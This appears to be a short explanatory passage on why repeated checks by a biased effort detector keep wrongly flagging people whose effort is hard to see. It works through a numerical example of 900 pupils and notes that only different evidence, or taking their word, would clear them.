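Monitoring is hardest on people whose effort is difficult to see. A driver in sunglasses may be watching the road, a patient with weak muscle signals may be straining, and a pupil who types only "48" may have filled a page with working. A second chance doesn't help these people much, because the detector will probably make the same mistake again.

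The earlier figure of 36 triers flagged twice assumed that errors are random. Suppose instead that the detector always misses the effort of 90 of the 900 triers, and wrongly flags one in nine of the other 810. It still flags 180 triers the first time, half from each group. After a second check, ten of the 810 have been flagged twice, along with all 90 whose effort it always misses. More checks of the same kind would clear those ten but not the 90. To clear the 90, the helper would need different evidence, such as photographs of the pupils' working, or it would have to take their word that they had tried.
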